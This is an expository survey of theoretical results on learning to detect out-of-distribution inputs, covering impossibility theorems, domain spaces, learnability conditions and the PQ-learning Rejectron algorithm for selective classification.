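# Theoretical limits on learning to detect out-of-distribution inputs

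## What an out-of-distribution detector is asked to guarantee

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning system does not come from the source that produced the system's training data. A detector accepts each input as familiar or flags it as unfamiliar. When an input is flagged, the system can abstain (decline to answer) to avoid a wrong answer, or it can hand control to a person. The detector learns only from familiar inputs, because nobody knows in advance which unfamiliar ones will turn up. Researchers in learning theory, the mathematical study of what can be learned from a finite sample, ask when guarantees are possible for such a detector.

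### Who wants the guarantee

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies a neural network that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft lands. In service, the camera may capture weather or light missing from the training set (covariate shift), or new kinds of object (semantic shift). The network's own confidence is an unreliable warning of either shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as one of the two if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs.

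The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states in an objective of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* that an applicant should build the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within specified boundaries, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". The applicant guarantees the learned component's performance inside those boundaries. The guidance is not yet binding, but EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* makes it the basis of a rulemaking task. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month public consultation on the first proposal, with a second planned for 2026.

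A range check, such as requiring brightness and altitude to stay within set limits, is easy to write down. Checking whether an input is in distribution is harder, and it is only one of several checks a monitor might make. Dario and colleagues separate it from checking whether the flight is within the operating conditions that the engineers specified, and from checking whether the network is likely to fail on a particular image. These checks can give different results, because a network can produce a correct output for an unusual image and an incorrect one for an ordinary image.

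### Two ways to be wrong

The in-distribution, or ID distribution, is the one that produced the training data. The out-of-distribution, or OOD, distribution is some other distribution from which the learner saw no samples in training. Whether an input is ID or OOD depends only on which distribution it came from, not on how odd it looks. The support of a distribution is the region of input space in which it produces inputs. If the two supports overlap, the same input could come from either distribution, so even the best possible detector will sometimes be wrong.

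The boundary is harder to place with real data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test photographs of a standard ten-class image set in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Nobody can say at which step the photographs become OOD. The theory avoids this problem by taking the two distributions as given.

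A detector can err in two ways. Its false-alarm rate, or ID risk, is the probability that it flags an input from the ID distribution. Its miss rate, or OOD risk, is the probability that it accepts an input from the OOD distribution. In use it meets a mixture of the two sources. Write π for the OOD probability, the share of test inputs that come from the OOD distribution, so that the test distribution is

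(1−π)·ID + π·OOD.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, charge the detector 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Its average loss on the mixture, the risk, is then

risk = (1−π)·(false-alarm rate) + π·(miss rate).

A detector that flags every input has a miss rate of zero, and one that accepts every input has a false-alarm rate of zero. Their risks are 1−π and π, respectively. A guarantee therefore has to bound both rates, and a bound on the risk at one value of π may not do so. If one input in a hundred is OOD, the detector that accepts everything has a risk of only 1% but misses every OOD input. In general, a bound on the risk guarantees only that the miss rate is at most that bound divided by π.

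Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, deal with this by treating π as unknown, since a learner without OOD data cannot estimate it. They require the detector to do nearly as well as the best available rule at every weighting of the two error rates from 0 to 1. At one end only false alarms count and at the other only misses, so neither trivial detector passes. They also require the system to classify familiar inputs correctly. Garov and Chaudhuri omit classification and consider only whether to accept or flag an input. They also prove that, when some rule makes no errors, knowing π in advance does not affect whether detection is learnable.

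Many detectors compute a score for each input and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. The area under the curve that plots this tradeoff (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen ID input scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. AUC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, and it does not depend on the threshold or π.

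### What a learning guarantee looks like

The standard guarantee in learning theory is called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. It is defined for a hypothesis class, which is the set of rules from which the learner chooses its output, and for a small error margin ε and a small failure probability δ. A PAC guarantee gives a sample size N(ε, δ) such that a learner with that many independent training examples will, with probability at least 1−δ, output a rule whose risk exceeds that of the best rule in the class by at most ε. The δ allows for unrepresentative samples, and the ε is needed because a finite sample rarely identifies the best rule exactly. When some rule in the class makes no errors, the problem is called realizable, and the guarantee bounds the risk itself by ε.

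In ordinary supervised learning, where each training example carries its correct label, the sample size N depends only on ε, δ and the hypothesis class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in their textbook chapter *Nonuniform Learnability* that the same N works for every labelling rule and data distribution, and that only classes of finite VC dimension allow this.

The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of rules is. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) give the usual definition in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points 0 or 1, some rule in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, suppose each rule labels the points inside one interval on a line 1 and all others 0. This class shatters any two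 points, since an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. It cannot shatter three, because no interval covers the outer two and leaves out the middle one, so its VC dimension is 2. If a rule may use any number of separate intervals, the VC dimension is infinite, and a perfect fit to the sample is no evidence about the next point because some rule in the class fits any labelling of any finite set of points.

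Supervised learning needs no assumption about the distribution because the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples. A rule that errs often at test time would very probably have erred on the training sample too, where the learner can count the errors and discard the rule. Mistakes in an unusual region of the input space add little to the test error if inputs rarely fall there, and if inputs often fall there, the training sample contains labelled examples from that region.

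OOD detection is a two-class problem in which one of the classes is missing from the training data. The learner can estimate its false-alarm rate by running the detector on fresh ID inputs and counting the flags, but it has no OOD inputs from which to estimate the miss rate. Suppose two worlds have the same ID distribution but different OOD distributions. The training data follow the same distribution in both, so the learner cannot adapt its detector to one world or the other. Suppose also that the detector accepts some region in which the first world never produces an OOD input. If the second world's OOD distribution lies entirely in that region, the detector misses every OOD input in that world, and more training data would not have revealed the problem. Fang and colleagues turn this observation into impossibility theorems.

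### Saying which worlds the guarantee covers

A guarantee for a detector therefore has to specify the conditions under which it holds. Fang et al. and Garov and Chaudhuri both do this with a domain space. A domain is a pair of one ID and one OOD distribution, and a domain space is the set of domains that the learner must be ready for. The learner is given the domain space but not told which domain in it is the actual one. All assumptions about the unseen data are made by choosing the domain space, and a smaller space is a stronger assumption.

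Suppose, for example, that the inputs are single numbers and the domain space contains every pair of ID and OOD distributions in which the OOD inputs lie outside the smallest interval containing all the ID inputs. A simple detector accepts whatever falls between the smallest and largest training inputs. It never accepts an OOD input, because none can fall in that range. Its false alarms are ID inputs that fall below the smallest training input or above the largest. For a tail that holds a share ε/2 of the ID probability, the chance that all n training inputs avoid it is at most (1−ε/2)ⁿ, so (2/ε)·ln(2/δ) training inputs keep the false-alarm rate at or below ε with probability at least 1−δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, that is 148 inputs, whatever the ID distribution is. This domain space is therefore uniformly learnable, meaning that one sample size, fixed in advance, reaches the desired accuracy for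 every domain in it.

Under a different assumption, the familiar inputs form k equally common clusters, each narrower than some known distance τ, and every OOD input lies farther than τ from all familiar ones. A detector that accepts whatever lies within τ of a training input again catches every OOD input, but it also flags familiar inputs from any cluster missing from the training sample. Reducing the expected share of missing clusters to about 5% takes roughly 3k training inputs, which is 30 for ten clusters and 3,000 for a thousand. If the domain space sets no limit on k, no single sample size is enough for every domain in it.

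The learner can still succeed in each domain. It keeps drawing familiar inputs, tests the detector on fresh ones, and stops once the detector rarely flags them. Garov and Chaudhuri call this non-uniform learnability, meaning that the learner reaches the desired accuracy in every domain, but the sample size it needs may depend on the domain and has no common bound. The difference matters to someone who has to approve a system, because under a non-uniform guarantee nobody can say before data collection starts how much data will be enough.

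### From inputs to states

So far, each test input has been an independent draw from a fixed mixture. This setup suits a photograph classifier better than an agent, which takes one action after another. An agent's policy is the rule that picks its actions, and a state is the situation it faces at a given moment, such as a position on a game board. When the agent has an opponent, a reachable state is one that the opponent can bring about through its own choices while the agent follows its policy. Reachable states can include ones that never occur in ordinary play, and adversaries have beaten strong Go programs by steering games into such positions.

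When the adversary chooses its inputs also matters. An oblivious adversary fixes them beforehand, while an adaptive adversary chooses them after seeing how the system has behaved, so it can probe for weak spots and return to them.

### Three promises

"The detector will notice unfamiliar inputs" can mean at least three things, and they differ enormously in strength.

The weakest guarantee is that the detector will miss few OOD inputs on average under one OOD distribution. Benchmarks provide evidence about this guarantee. For instance, Guérin and colleagues tested monitors on 27 OOD datasets, and each of their results concerns one of those datasets paired with one in-distribution image set. If an engineer can identify the OOD distribution in advance and collect a sample from it, the problem becomes ordinary supervised learning, because both classes now have training data.

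Fang and colleagues want a detector that works for various OOD distributions, not just some specified ones. Learnability over a domain space guarantees few misses under every OOD distribution in a set, so the strength of the guarantee depends on how large the set is. The guarantee still allows some misses, and a detector that misses one OOD input in a thousand under each distribution in the set may well meet it.

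A miss rate of one in a thousand is acceptable only if nobody is searching for the misses. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds a single input that a classifier gets wrong can simply repeat it. Likewise, an opponent who finds one reachable state that a detector wrongly accepts can aim for that state in every game, and the miss rate in those games is then close to 100%. Protecting against such an opponent requires a guarantee that the detector flags every unfamiliar state the opponent can reach.

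For a fixed, non-random detector, the every-distribution promise implies the no-missed-state promise if the set of OOD distributions includes, for each unfamiliar input, a distribution that produces only that input. The detector's miss rate on each of these distributions is either 0 or 1, so if it is below 1 on all of them, the detector misses no unfamiliar input.

### Three views

Researchers disagree about how much a detector can guarantee and whether detection is the right goal. Fang and colleagues hold that the limits are fundamental because detection is learnable only under special conditions on the domain space and the hypothesis class, so nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Garov and Chaudhuri hold that ordinary assumptions, such as a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, turn several of the negative results into positive ones, especially if non-uniform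 learnability is enough. Goldwasser and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Guérin and colleagues would have the system check whether its answer is reliable instead of whether the input is new, since only a wrong answer can do damage, whether or not the input is new.

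## The case that detection is impossible without assumptions

Fang and colleagues argue that the limits are fundamental. They define what a learner would have to achieve if it knew neither π nor the OOD distribution, then derive a condition that every successful learner must satisfy. The condition fails in very simple examples, including some in which familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Garov and Chaudhuri, who are more optimistic about detection in general, have since strengthened this part of the case.

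### What a successful learner has to do

In this setting the system returns one of K class labels when it accepts an input, and an extra label, K+1, when it flags one. Its training sample S contains n labelled inputs from the ID distribution and nothing else. Write A(S) for the rule that a learning algorithm A produces from S, and R_π(h) for the risk of a rule h when the OOD probability is π. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable, for a given domain space and hypothesis class, if there is an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that falls to zero as n grows such that

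E[R_π(A(S))] − inf R_π(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the space and every π from 0 to 1. Here E is the average over training samples, and inf is the lowest risk that rules in the class can reach or approach at that π.

The learner is judged against the best rule in the class, so if even that rule makes many mistakes on some domain, the learner is allowed to make as many. But this benchmark depends on π, the fraction of inputs that are OOD, and the training sample does not. The algorithm therefore cannot produce one rule if 1% of inputs are OOD and a different rule if half are.

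The requirement about π can also be built into the domain space. If the space contains the versions of each of its domains at every other π, then a learner that succeeds on every domain at its own π also succeeds on each domain at every π. Fang and colleagues prove that the two formulations are equivalent and use spaces of this kind from then on.

### The linear condition

The risk of any single rule is a weighted sum of its ID risk and its OOD risk. The linear condition is the much stronger requirement that the best achievable risks add up in the same way:

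best mixed risk at π = (1−π)·(best ID risk) + π·(best OOD risk)

for every domain and every π below 1, where "best" means the infimum over the hypothesis class. On the right-hand side, one rule may achieve the best ID risk and a completely different rule the best OOD risk. On the left-hand side, a single rule has to do both jobs. The left side can never be smaller than the right, because no rule beats either of the two separate optima. The condition rules out its being larger.

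A learner that sees only ID data cannot succeed unless this condition holds. Suppose that an algorithm meets the definition. At π = 0 only ID inputs count, so the ID risk of its output is, on average, within ε(n) of the best ID risk. At π = 1 only OOD inputs count, so the OOD risk is, on average, within ε(n) of the best OOD risk. Because the algorithm sees only ID data, its output does not depend on π, and both bounds apply to the same output. Its average mixed risk at any π is therefore at most ε(n) above the right-hand side of the condition. The best mixed risk is no higher than that, and since ε(n) shrinks to zero, the two sides must be equal.

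Fang and colleagues prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient when the domain space contains one pair of distributions, combined with every value of π. The learner may then know both distributions exactly, so only π is unknown. If the condition holds, some rule comes as close as desired to both optima at once, and the learner can output that rule without looking at any data. If the condition fails, detection is not learnable with any amount of data.

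### When the two distributions overlap

Let the ID distribution be uniform on the interval [0, 2] and the OOD distribution uniform on [1, 3], with π = 0.5. A detector that accepts only inputs in [0, 2] has no false alarms, and one that accepts only inputs below 1 has no misses. Each error rate can be zero on its own, so the right-hand side of the linear condition is zero.

No single detector comes close to that. The best rule accepts inputs below 1, which are certainly ID, and flags inputs above 2, which are certainly OOD. Between 1 and 2, the two distributions have the same density. A quarter of all test inputs are ID inputs from this range, and another quarter are OOD inputs from it. Accepting inputs in this range misses the OOD quarter, while flagging them raises false alarms on the ID quarter. The best mixed risk is therefore 0.25, so the linear condition fails.

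More generally, the best risk in this example is min(π, 1−π)/2, achieved by accepting the shared stretch when π is below one half and flagging it when π is above one half. If π is unknown, a learner can hedge by flagging each input between 1 and 2 with probability 0.5. Its risk is then 0.25 at every π, which is optimal at π = 0.5 and about 0.25 too high when π is close to 0 or 1. Any other probability gives a higher risk at one end of π's range.

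Fang and colleagues generalise the example. If a domain space contains a domain whose ID and OOD distributions overlap, and the hypothesis class can bring each of the two risks to zero separately on that domain, then detection is not learnable. Their impossibility theorem for the space of all domains follows if the class contains two rules that differ in what they accept. If one rule accepts an input x and the other flags it, the space includes a domain in which both distributions always produce x, with the class label that the accepting rule gives it. The accepting rule makes no errors on ID inputs and the flagging rule makes none on OOD inputs, but every rule is wrong about either all ID inputs or all OOD inputs.

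Nobody would expect a detector to separate two identical distributions, so this theorem mostly establishes that some assumption is necessary. A related result about neural networks is harder to dismiss. With a single ID class, one overlapping domain anywhere in the domain space, even one that is not extreme, makes detection unlearnable if the detector is a fully connected network or a threshold on one of several standard scores computed from such a network. Fang and colleagues suspect that this matters for near-OOD detection, in which unfamiliar inputs resemble familiar ones in content or style. For example, a detector trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, may have to flag photographs from the hundred classes of the related CIFAR-100. Some of these tasks may involve overlap, in which case the theorem would apply, but the researchers leave the feasibility of near-OOD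 detection as an open question. They also conjecture that with several ID classes, detection could be learnable in some special cases of overlap, because ID classes that overlap with one another keep the best ID risk above zero, and the argument then no longer applies.

### When they do not overlap

The obvious reply is to assume that the overlap away. In the separate space, as Fang and colleagues call it, the domain space contains every domain whose ID and OOD supports are disjoint. With the right rule, a detector could be perfect on every one of these domains. They prove that detection is still not learnable if three things are true of the hypothesis class:

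- for every input, some rule in the class flags it;
- the VC dimension of the accept-or-flag verdicts is finite;
- there is no upper limit on the number of inputs that a rule can accept.

These conditions are mild. Standard feed-forward networks have finite VC dimension, and they satisfy the other two conditions whenever the set of possible inputs is infinite. For fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that disjoint supports are enough for detection to be learnable only if that set is finite.

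Detectors that accept one interval of the number line and flag everything else satisfy all three conditions. Suppose that familiar inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and [3, 4], the only OOD input is 2, and π = 0.5. Accepting [0, 4] causes no false alarms, and accepting only [0, 1] causes no misses, but no single interval accepts all the familiar inputs and still flags 2. The best mixed risk is again 0.25, even though the familiar and OOD inputs don't overlap in this example.

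A richer class does not avoid this problem if its VC dimension is finite, as a counting argument shows. Suppose the familiar inputs are drawn uniformly from some subset of 20 points on a line. The OOD distribution might put all its probability on any one of the remaining points, and the training data follow the same distribution whichever point it is. The detector therefore has to flag every remaining point with high probability while accepting nearly all of the subset. To succeed for every possible subset, the learner needs a rule close to each of the 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, ways of dividing the 20 points. Intervals produce only 211 patterns on these points. If one wrong verdict in 20 is acceptable, each pattern is close enough to 21 subsets, so intervals cover at most 4,431 of them. For any class of finite VC dimension, the number of patterns grows no faster than a power of the number of points,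 while the number of subsets doubles with each point added, so with enough points some subsets have no close rule in the class.

In supervised learning, the guarantee still holds when the class of rules is too limited to fit the truth, because the learner only has to match the best rule in the class. In detection, however, some rule in the class is perfect at π = 0 and some rule, possibly a different one, is perfect at π = 1. The learner therefore has to be nearly perfect on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, and the class may contain no single rule that is.

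Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for AUC, where the learner ranks inputs from least to most familiar instead of using a threshold. Over all domains, detection is not learnable under AUC if the class contains two rankings that put some pair of inputs in opposite orders. Over domains with disjoint supports, it is not learnable if every input comes strictly last in some ranking, the class of pairwise comparisons has finite VC dimension d, and there are at least (28d + 14)·log(14d + 7) possible inputs.

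A small example shows why detection can be impossible without assumptions when the ID and OOD domains overlap. Suppose there are only two inputs, a and b, and the ID distribution produces each half the time. In one world the OOD distribution always produces a, and in another it always produces b. If the learner ranks b as more familiar, its AUC is 0.75 in the first world and 0.25 in the second. The opposite ranking swaps these values, and a tie gives 0.5 in both worlds. Whatever the learner does, its AUC averages 0.5 over the two worlds, although a learner that knew which world it was in could reach 0.75.

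### Allowing every possible rule

The theorem for disjoint supports leaves open whether detection becomes learnable if the class contains every rule, or if the learner can draw any amount of data, with no sample size fixed in advance. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it does not, even with both changes. For the space of all domains with disjoint supports, detection is not even non-uniformly learnable when the detector may accept any set of inputs.

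The proof relies on placing a single unfamiliar point where the learner has no chance of finding it. It starts with a world, here called the gapless world, in which familiar inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the OOD input is always 2. To produce a detector, a learner must eventually stop drawing data, so there is some number of draws within which it stops with, say, 99% probability. Suppose this number is 1,000.

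For any point y in [0, 1], we can build a gapped world around it. We cut a very narrow interval containing y out of the ID support, move the probability that lay there to the isolated point 3, and let the OOD distribution always produce y. Because y lies strictly inside the gap, the two supports are disjoint, as the assumption requires. Removing only y would not be enough, because a support includes every point that has familiar inputs arbitrarily close to it, so y would still belong to the ID support and the two supports would overlap.

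If the gap is 0.00001 wide, the chance that any of 1,000 draws from [0, 1] would have landed in it is just under 1%. When none does, the learner receives the same data in both worlds and produces the same detector. Letting the learner keep drawing therefore does not help. It stops because the data look uniform, and a learner that kept drawing until it found a gap would never stop in the gapless world.

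The rest is arithmetic. Suppose that the learner's expected risk is at most λ on every domain with disjoint supports. In a gapped world, accepting y means missing every OOD input, which costs π. As the gap narrows, the probability that the detector accepts y therefore cannot exceed λ/π. This is true for every y, because y could have been anywhere. Averaging over all positions of y, the detector accepts at most a share λ/π of the interval [0, 1]. But in the gapless world the whole of that interval is familiar, so the false-alarm rate there is at least 1 − λ/π, and

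λ ≥ (1−π)·(1 − λ/π).

Rearranging gives λ ≥ π(1−π), so no learning rule has an expected risk below π(1−π) on every domain with disjoint supports. The bound is 0.25 at π = 0.5 and 0.09 at π = 0.1.

The same construction supports a slightly stronger conclusion than the published one, namely that over this domain space no detector is guaranteed to do better than one that ignores its input. Garov and Chaudhuri take the misses from the gapped worlds and the false alarms from the gapless one, but the detector raises practically the same false alarms in a gapped world. If it accepts a share q of the interval on average, its false-alarm rate is about 1−q and its miss rate, averaged over the position of y, is about q. The two rates add up to about 1, as they would if the detector flagged inputs at random. The average risk is therefore at least about min(π, 1−π), which is the risk of the better of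 two trivial detectors, one that accepts everything and one that flags everything.

The construction puts all the OOD distribution's probability on one invisible point, which is strange but not essential, since Garov and Chaudhuri remark that it can be modified to use only continuous distributions. A more serious objection is that someone has to choose the gap after finding out how much data the learner will draw. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge this, noting that their analysis lets an adversary pick the domain, which doesn't happen when people evaluate detectors on benchmarks. They suggest that an average-case analysis might yield more positive results. This limits what the theorem implies about ordinary changes in data, but it is much less reassuring to anyone who wants a guarantee against an adversary.

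### Simplicity does not help either

The construction also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 conference paper that Fang and colleagues extended in their 2024 article. They had proposed that detection is learnable if the hypothesis class is learnable in the ordinary supervised sense and if, in every domain, some rule comes as close as desired to the best ID risk and the best OOD risk at once. These conditions would have been a natural fix, since they exclude both overlap and classes that are too limited.

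In the gapped worlds, a rule that accepts everything familiar except the single point y makes no errors. The class of all rules that leave out one point has VC dimension 1, because no rule in it leaves out two points. (As printed, the class does not include the isolated point 3, which every rule must also accept. Adding it leaves the VC dimension at 1.) The class is therefore about as simple as possible and contains a perfect rule for every domain, yet Garov and Chaudhuri have shown that no learner finds the right one. The conjecture required a good rule for each domain separately, but a learner needs one rule that is good for all the domains it cannot tell apart from its data.

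A simple domain space does not guarantee learnability either. Garov and Chaudhuri adapt the VC dimension to domain spaces. A domain space shatters a set of points if, for every way of dividing the set in two, it contains a domain whose ID support covers exactly one part and whose OOD support covers the other. The gapped worlds have VC dimension 1 in this sense too, since each has only one OOD point. Finite VC dimension is equivalent to learnability in supervised learning, but it is not sufficient for learnability in detection.

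A no-free-lunch theorem shows that detection is not uniformly learnable if the domain space has infinite VC dimension and any way of redistributing probability within the supports of one of its domains gives another domain in the space. This holds even if the detector may accept any set of inputs. For a learner that uses at most N training inputs, the proof starts with 3N points that the space shatters. A random 2N of them are the in-distribution (ID) inputs, each equally likely, and the other N are the OOD inputs. The learner sees at most N of the ID points, and nothing distinguishes the remaining ID points from the OOD ones. If it flags every unseen point, it raises a false alarm on at least half of all ID inputs, and if it accepts them all, it misses every OOD input. On some of these domains, its expected risk is at least min(π, (1−π)/2), where π is the probability that an input is OOD.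 This bound is 0.25 when π = 0.5.

This argument also shows that the exception for finite input spaces has little practical value if disjoint supports are the only assumption. The space then shatters any set of inputs, so the argument applies until a learner has more than a third as many training examples as there are possible inputs. Digital images form a finite set, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 256 levels in each colour channel, has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, a number with about 7,400 digits.

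Garov and Chaudhuri give one more example that looks simple. The ID inputs are whole numbers, nearly all of them spread evenly over 1 to 2N with one number left out, and that number is the only OOD input. The ID and OOD supports both have VC dimension 1. After N−1 draws, more than half of the numbers are still unseen, and the learner cannot tell which of them is the OOD input and which are unseen by chance. The lower bound on the risk is the same as in the no-free-lunch theorem.

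### Two worlds with the same data

All of these proofs rest on the fact that a learner cannot adapt its detector to one of two worlds if the training data follow the same distribution in both. Suppose an input y is familiar in one such world and unfamiliar in the other. The detector flags y with the same probability in both, so if it wrongly flags y with probability β where y is familiar, it also catches y with probability β where y is unfamiliar. If the distributions of the training data differ slightly, with no event's probability differing by more than η between the two worlds, the chance of catching y is at most β + η. In the example with 1,000 draws and a gap of 0.00001, η is about 0.01, so a detector that flags y 5% of the time in the world without the gap catches it at most about 6% of the time in the world with the gap.

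Statisticians put this in terms of a test's level, which bounds its false-alarm rate, and its power, the probability that it raises an alarm when it should. Zheng, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a compact version in *Learning to Test*, a paper from outside the OOD detection literature. They study how to check whether a physical system such as a power grid will stay stable when its operating conditions change. They have records of how the grid behaved under ordinary conditions. For new conditions, such as extreme weather or the load from large data centres, they know the conditions but have no records of the grid's behaviour, because experimenting on a grid is expensive and risky. They want to test whether the probability of instability under the new conditions exceeds some tolerance.

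Suppose the share of new conditions that fall outside the old records exceeds the tolerance. Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that behave identically under all the old conditions. One remains stable under the new conditions too, while the other becomes unstable whenever conditions leave the old range. The old records and the list of new conditions have the same distribution for both systems, so any test raises an alarm with the same probability for both. A test that raises a false alarm about the stable system with probability at most β therefore warns about the unstable one with probability at most β. The tester can examine a whole batch of new inputs and see that they are new, but not whether they would make the system unstable.

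The argument holds regardless of the detector's architecture, its computing power or the size of its training set. The only way around it is an assumption that excludes one of the two worlds or makes their data differ. Zheng and colleagues assume that, in the representation their network learns, stable cases look the same before and after the change, as do unstable ones, and only the proportion of the two may change. They say explicitly that training does not enforce this. For OOD detection, assuming a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs would exclude the narrow gaps. Garov and Chaudhuri's positive results depend on this kind of assumption.

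I think that this is where the view that the limits are fundamental is at its most secure.

### If the learner knew π

A good objection to the argument from overlap is that it assumes the learner does not know π. In the example with [0, 2] and [1, 3], the learner failed only because it had to use one detector for every π, so telling it π removes the difficulty. Garov and Chaudhuri themselves note that the proof that overlap rules out learning does not carry over to a learner that knows π. With π given, detection is learnable for some domain spaces that contain overlapping distributions.

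The objection is correct but matters less than it seems to, because learnability only means matching the best rule, and when the distributions overlap, the best rule may be a bad detector. If π = 0.1 in the interval example, the best rule accepts everything from 0 to 2. Its risk is only 0.05, but it misses half of all OOD inputs. A learner that knows π can match this rule exactly and so satisfy the definition, yet still be unreliable at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

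Knowing π also does not reveal where the OOD inputs are. Take the inputs a and b again, each making up half of the ID distribution, and suppose the learner knows that π = 0.5. In the world where a is the OOD input, the best rule flags a and accepts b, with a risk of 0.25. In the world where b is the OOD input, the opposite rule has the same risk. Every rule has an average risk of 0.5 over the two worlds, so in at least one of them its risk is at least 0.25 above the best. The impossibility theorems for AUC show this in general, because AUC does not depend on π.

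Garov and Chaudhuri prove that knowing π makes no difference to learnability when every domain has a rule in the class that makes no errors. Disjoint supports guarantee such a rule if the detector may accept any set of inputs, but not if it may accept only a single interval. The proof uses the fact that a detector whose risk is at most ε·min(π, 1−π) at one value of π has both error rates at most ε, and therefore a risk of at most ε at every other value. So a learner that can make the risk arbitrarily small when π is known can do the same when π is unknown. The floor of π(1−π) applies to learners that know π.

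## Judging whether an answer is reliable, given a batch of test inputs

The impossibility proofs count every unfamiliar input that a detector accepts as an error, even if the system would have handled it correctly. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a number lies in some unknown interval, and its training data show that 2 and 5 both do. Then 3.7 does too, even if no training input was near it. A detector that accepts 3.7 may have missed an OOD input, but the classifier's answer is right. An input just above 5 may be in-distribution and still get a wrong answer. If the goal is reliable answers, a system need not recognise novelty, provided that it abstains wherever its answer could be wrong.

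Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2020 that a learner can come close to this standard for arbitrary test inputs, not only for small perturbations of familiar ones. The theorem's two main conditions are that the correct labelling rule belongs to a known hypothesis class of finite VC dimension, and that the learner sees a batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer.

### The learner moves last

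The learner uses n labelled training inputs from the ID distribution to choose a classifier h, which then stays fixed. Next, n fresh test inputs are drawn from the same distribution, and an adversary can replace any number of them with inputs of its choice. The adversary is *white-box*, meaning that it can look inside the classifier. It also knows the training data, the fresh inputs, the correct rule and the learner's code. The learner sees the batch only after the adversary has finished, and then chooses the set S of inputs that it will answer.

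If the learner had to choose S first, the adversary could fill the batch with copies of one accepted input that h gets wrong. When the learner chooses S after seeing the batch, it can reject those copies because the training data have no such cluster there. The algorithms are deterministic, so the adversary can still run them to predict S for any batch it is considering, but it cannot change the batch while keeping S fixed.

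Goldwasser and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten letters. They trained on 56,000 images of eight lower-case letters and built two test sets. Half of each set was new images of lower-case letters. In one set, the other half was capitals. For the other set, they took one misclassified image of each letter and added 3,000 near-copies, each with a single pixel changed imperceptibly. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data alone when to abstain, had an error rate of 0.81% on the set with capitals and 76.78% on the set with copies. A much cruder method did well on both sets. It trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images and, with a suitable threshold, rejects any image that clearly looks like a test image.

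### PQ learning

The formal definition takes its name from the two distributions involved. P is the ID distribution, and Q is the distribution of everything the system meets in use, so it corresponds to the whole mixture (1−π)·ID + π·OOD. Write f for the correct rule and C for the class it belongs to. A learner *PQ-learns* C if, with probability at least 1−δ, its h and S satisfy

Pr_P[x is rejected] + Pr_Q[x is accepted and h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

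for all distributions P and Q and every rule f in C, once the samples are large enough.

The first term is the false-alarm rate. The second replaces the miss rate and counts an accepted input only if the answer is wrong. The definition doesn't limit rejections under Q, because a system whose test inputs mostly come from a new distribution should reject many of them. A small π weakens the bound, as it does any bound on a mixture.

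The definition of PQ learning does not allow the white-box adversary. Whoever picks Q may know f, P and the algorithm but not h, and the test inputs are drawn independently from Q. These restrictions let the guarantee extend to future inputs from Q. The white-box adversary belongs to the transductive setting, where the guarantee covers only the given batch of test inputs.

### How Rejectron works

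The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, Rejectron, looks for places where the training data leave the answer open:

1. Choose a rule h in C that fits all the training labels.
2. Search C for a rival rule that agrees with h on every training input and disagrees with it on as many of the still-accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If the two disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input on which they differ and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and answer everything that remains with h.

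The search scores each rival by the share of the batch made up of accepted inputs on which it disagrees with h, minus n+1 times the share of training inputs on which it disagrees with h. A single disagreement on the training data lowers the score by (n+1)/n, while disagreements on the batch can raise it by at most 1, so the highest-scoring rival always agrees with h on every training input.

Rejectron can bound the errors without identifying the correct rule f, because f is itself a possible rival to h. f agrees with h on every training input, since both fit the labels. If h were wrong on accepted inputs making up more than a share ε of the batch, f would disagree with h on exactly those inputs, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

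The bound on false alarms comes from the training data. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds, and h and a limited number of rivals from C define the accepted region. A region that simple, if it contains all n training inputs, very probably contains nearly all of P as well. For a class of VC dimension d, the false-alarm rate on the fresh ID inputs is, with probability at least 1−δ, at most

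(1/n)·[(2d/ε)·log(2n) + log(1/δ)],

with logarithms to base 2. A smaller ε allows fewer errors but more rounds, and therefore more false alarms.

Suppose the positive inputs form an unknown interval on a line. The positive training inputs run from 2 to 5, the nearest negative ones are at 1 and 7, and h is the interval [2, 5]. An interval from just above 1 to just below 7 fits the training data equally well, so Rejectron rejects inputs between 1 and 2 and between 5 and 7 if enough test inputs fall there. It answers everything else, including an input of 400. That input is far from all the training data, but the negative answer must be right, because any interval containing both 400 and the positive training inputs would also contain 7.

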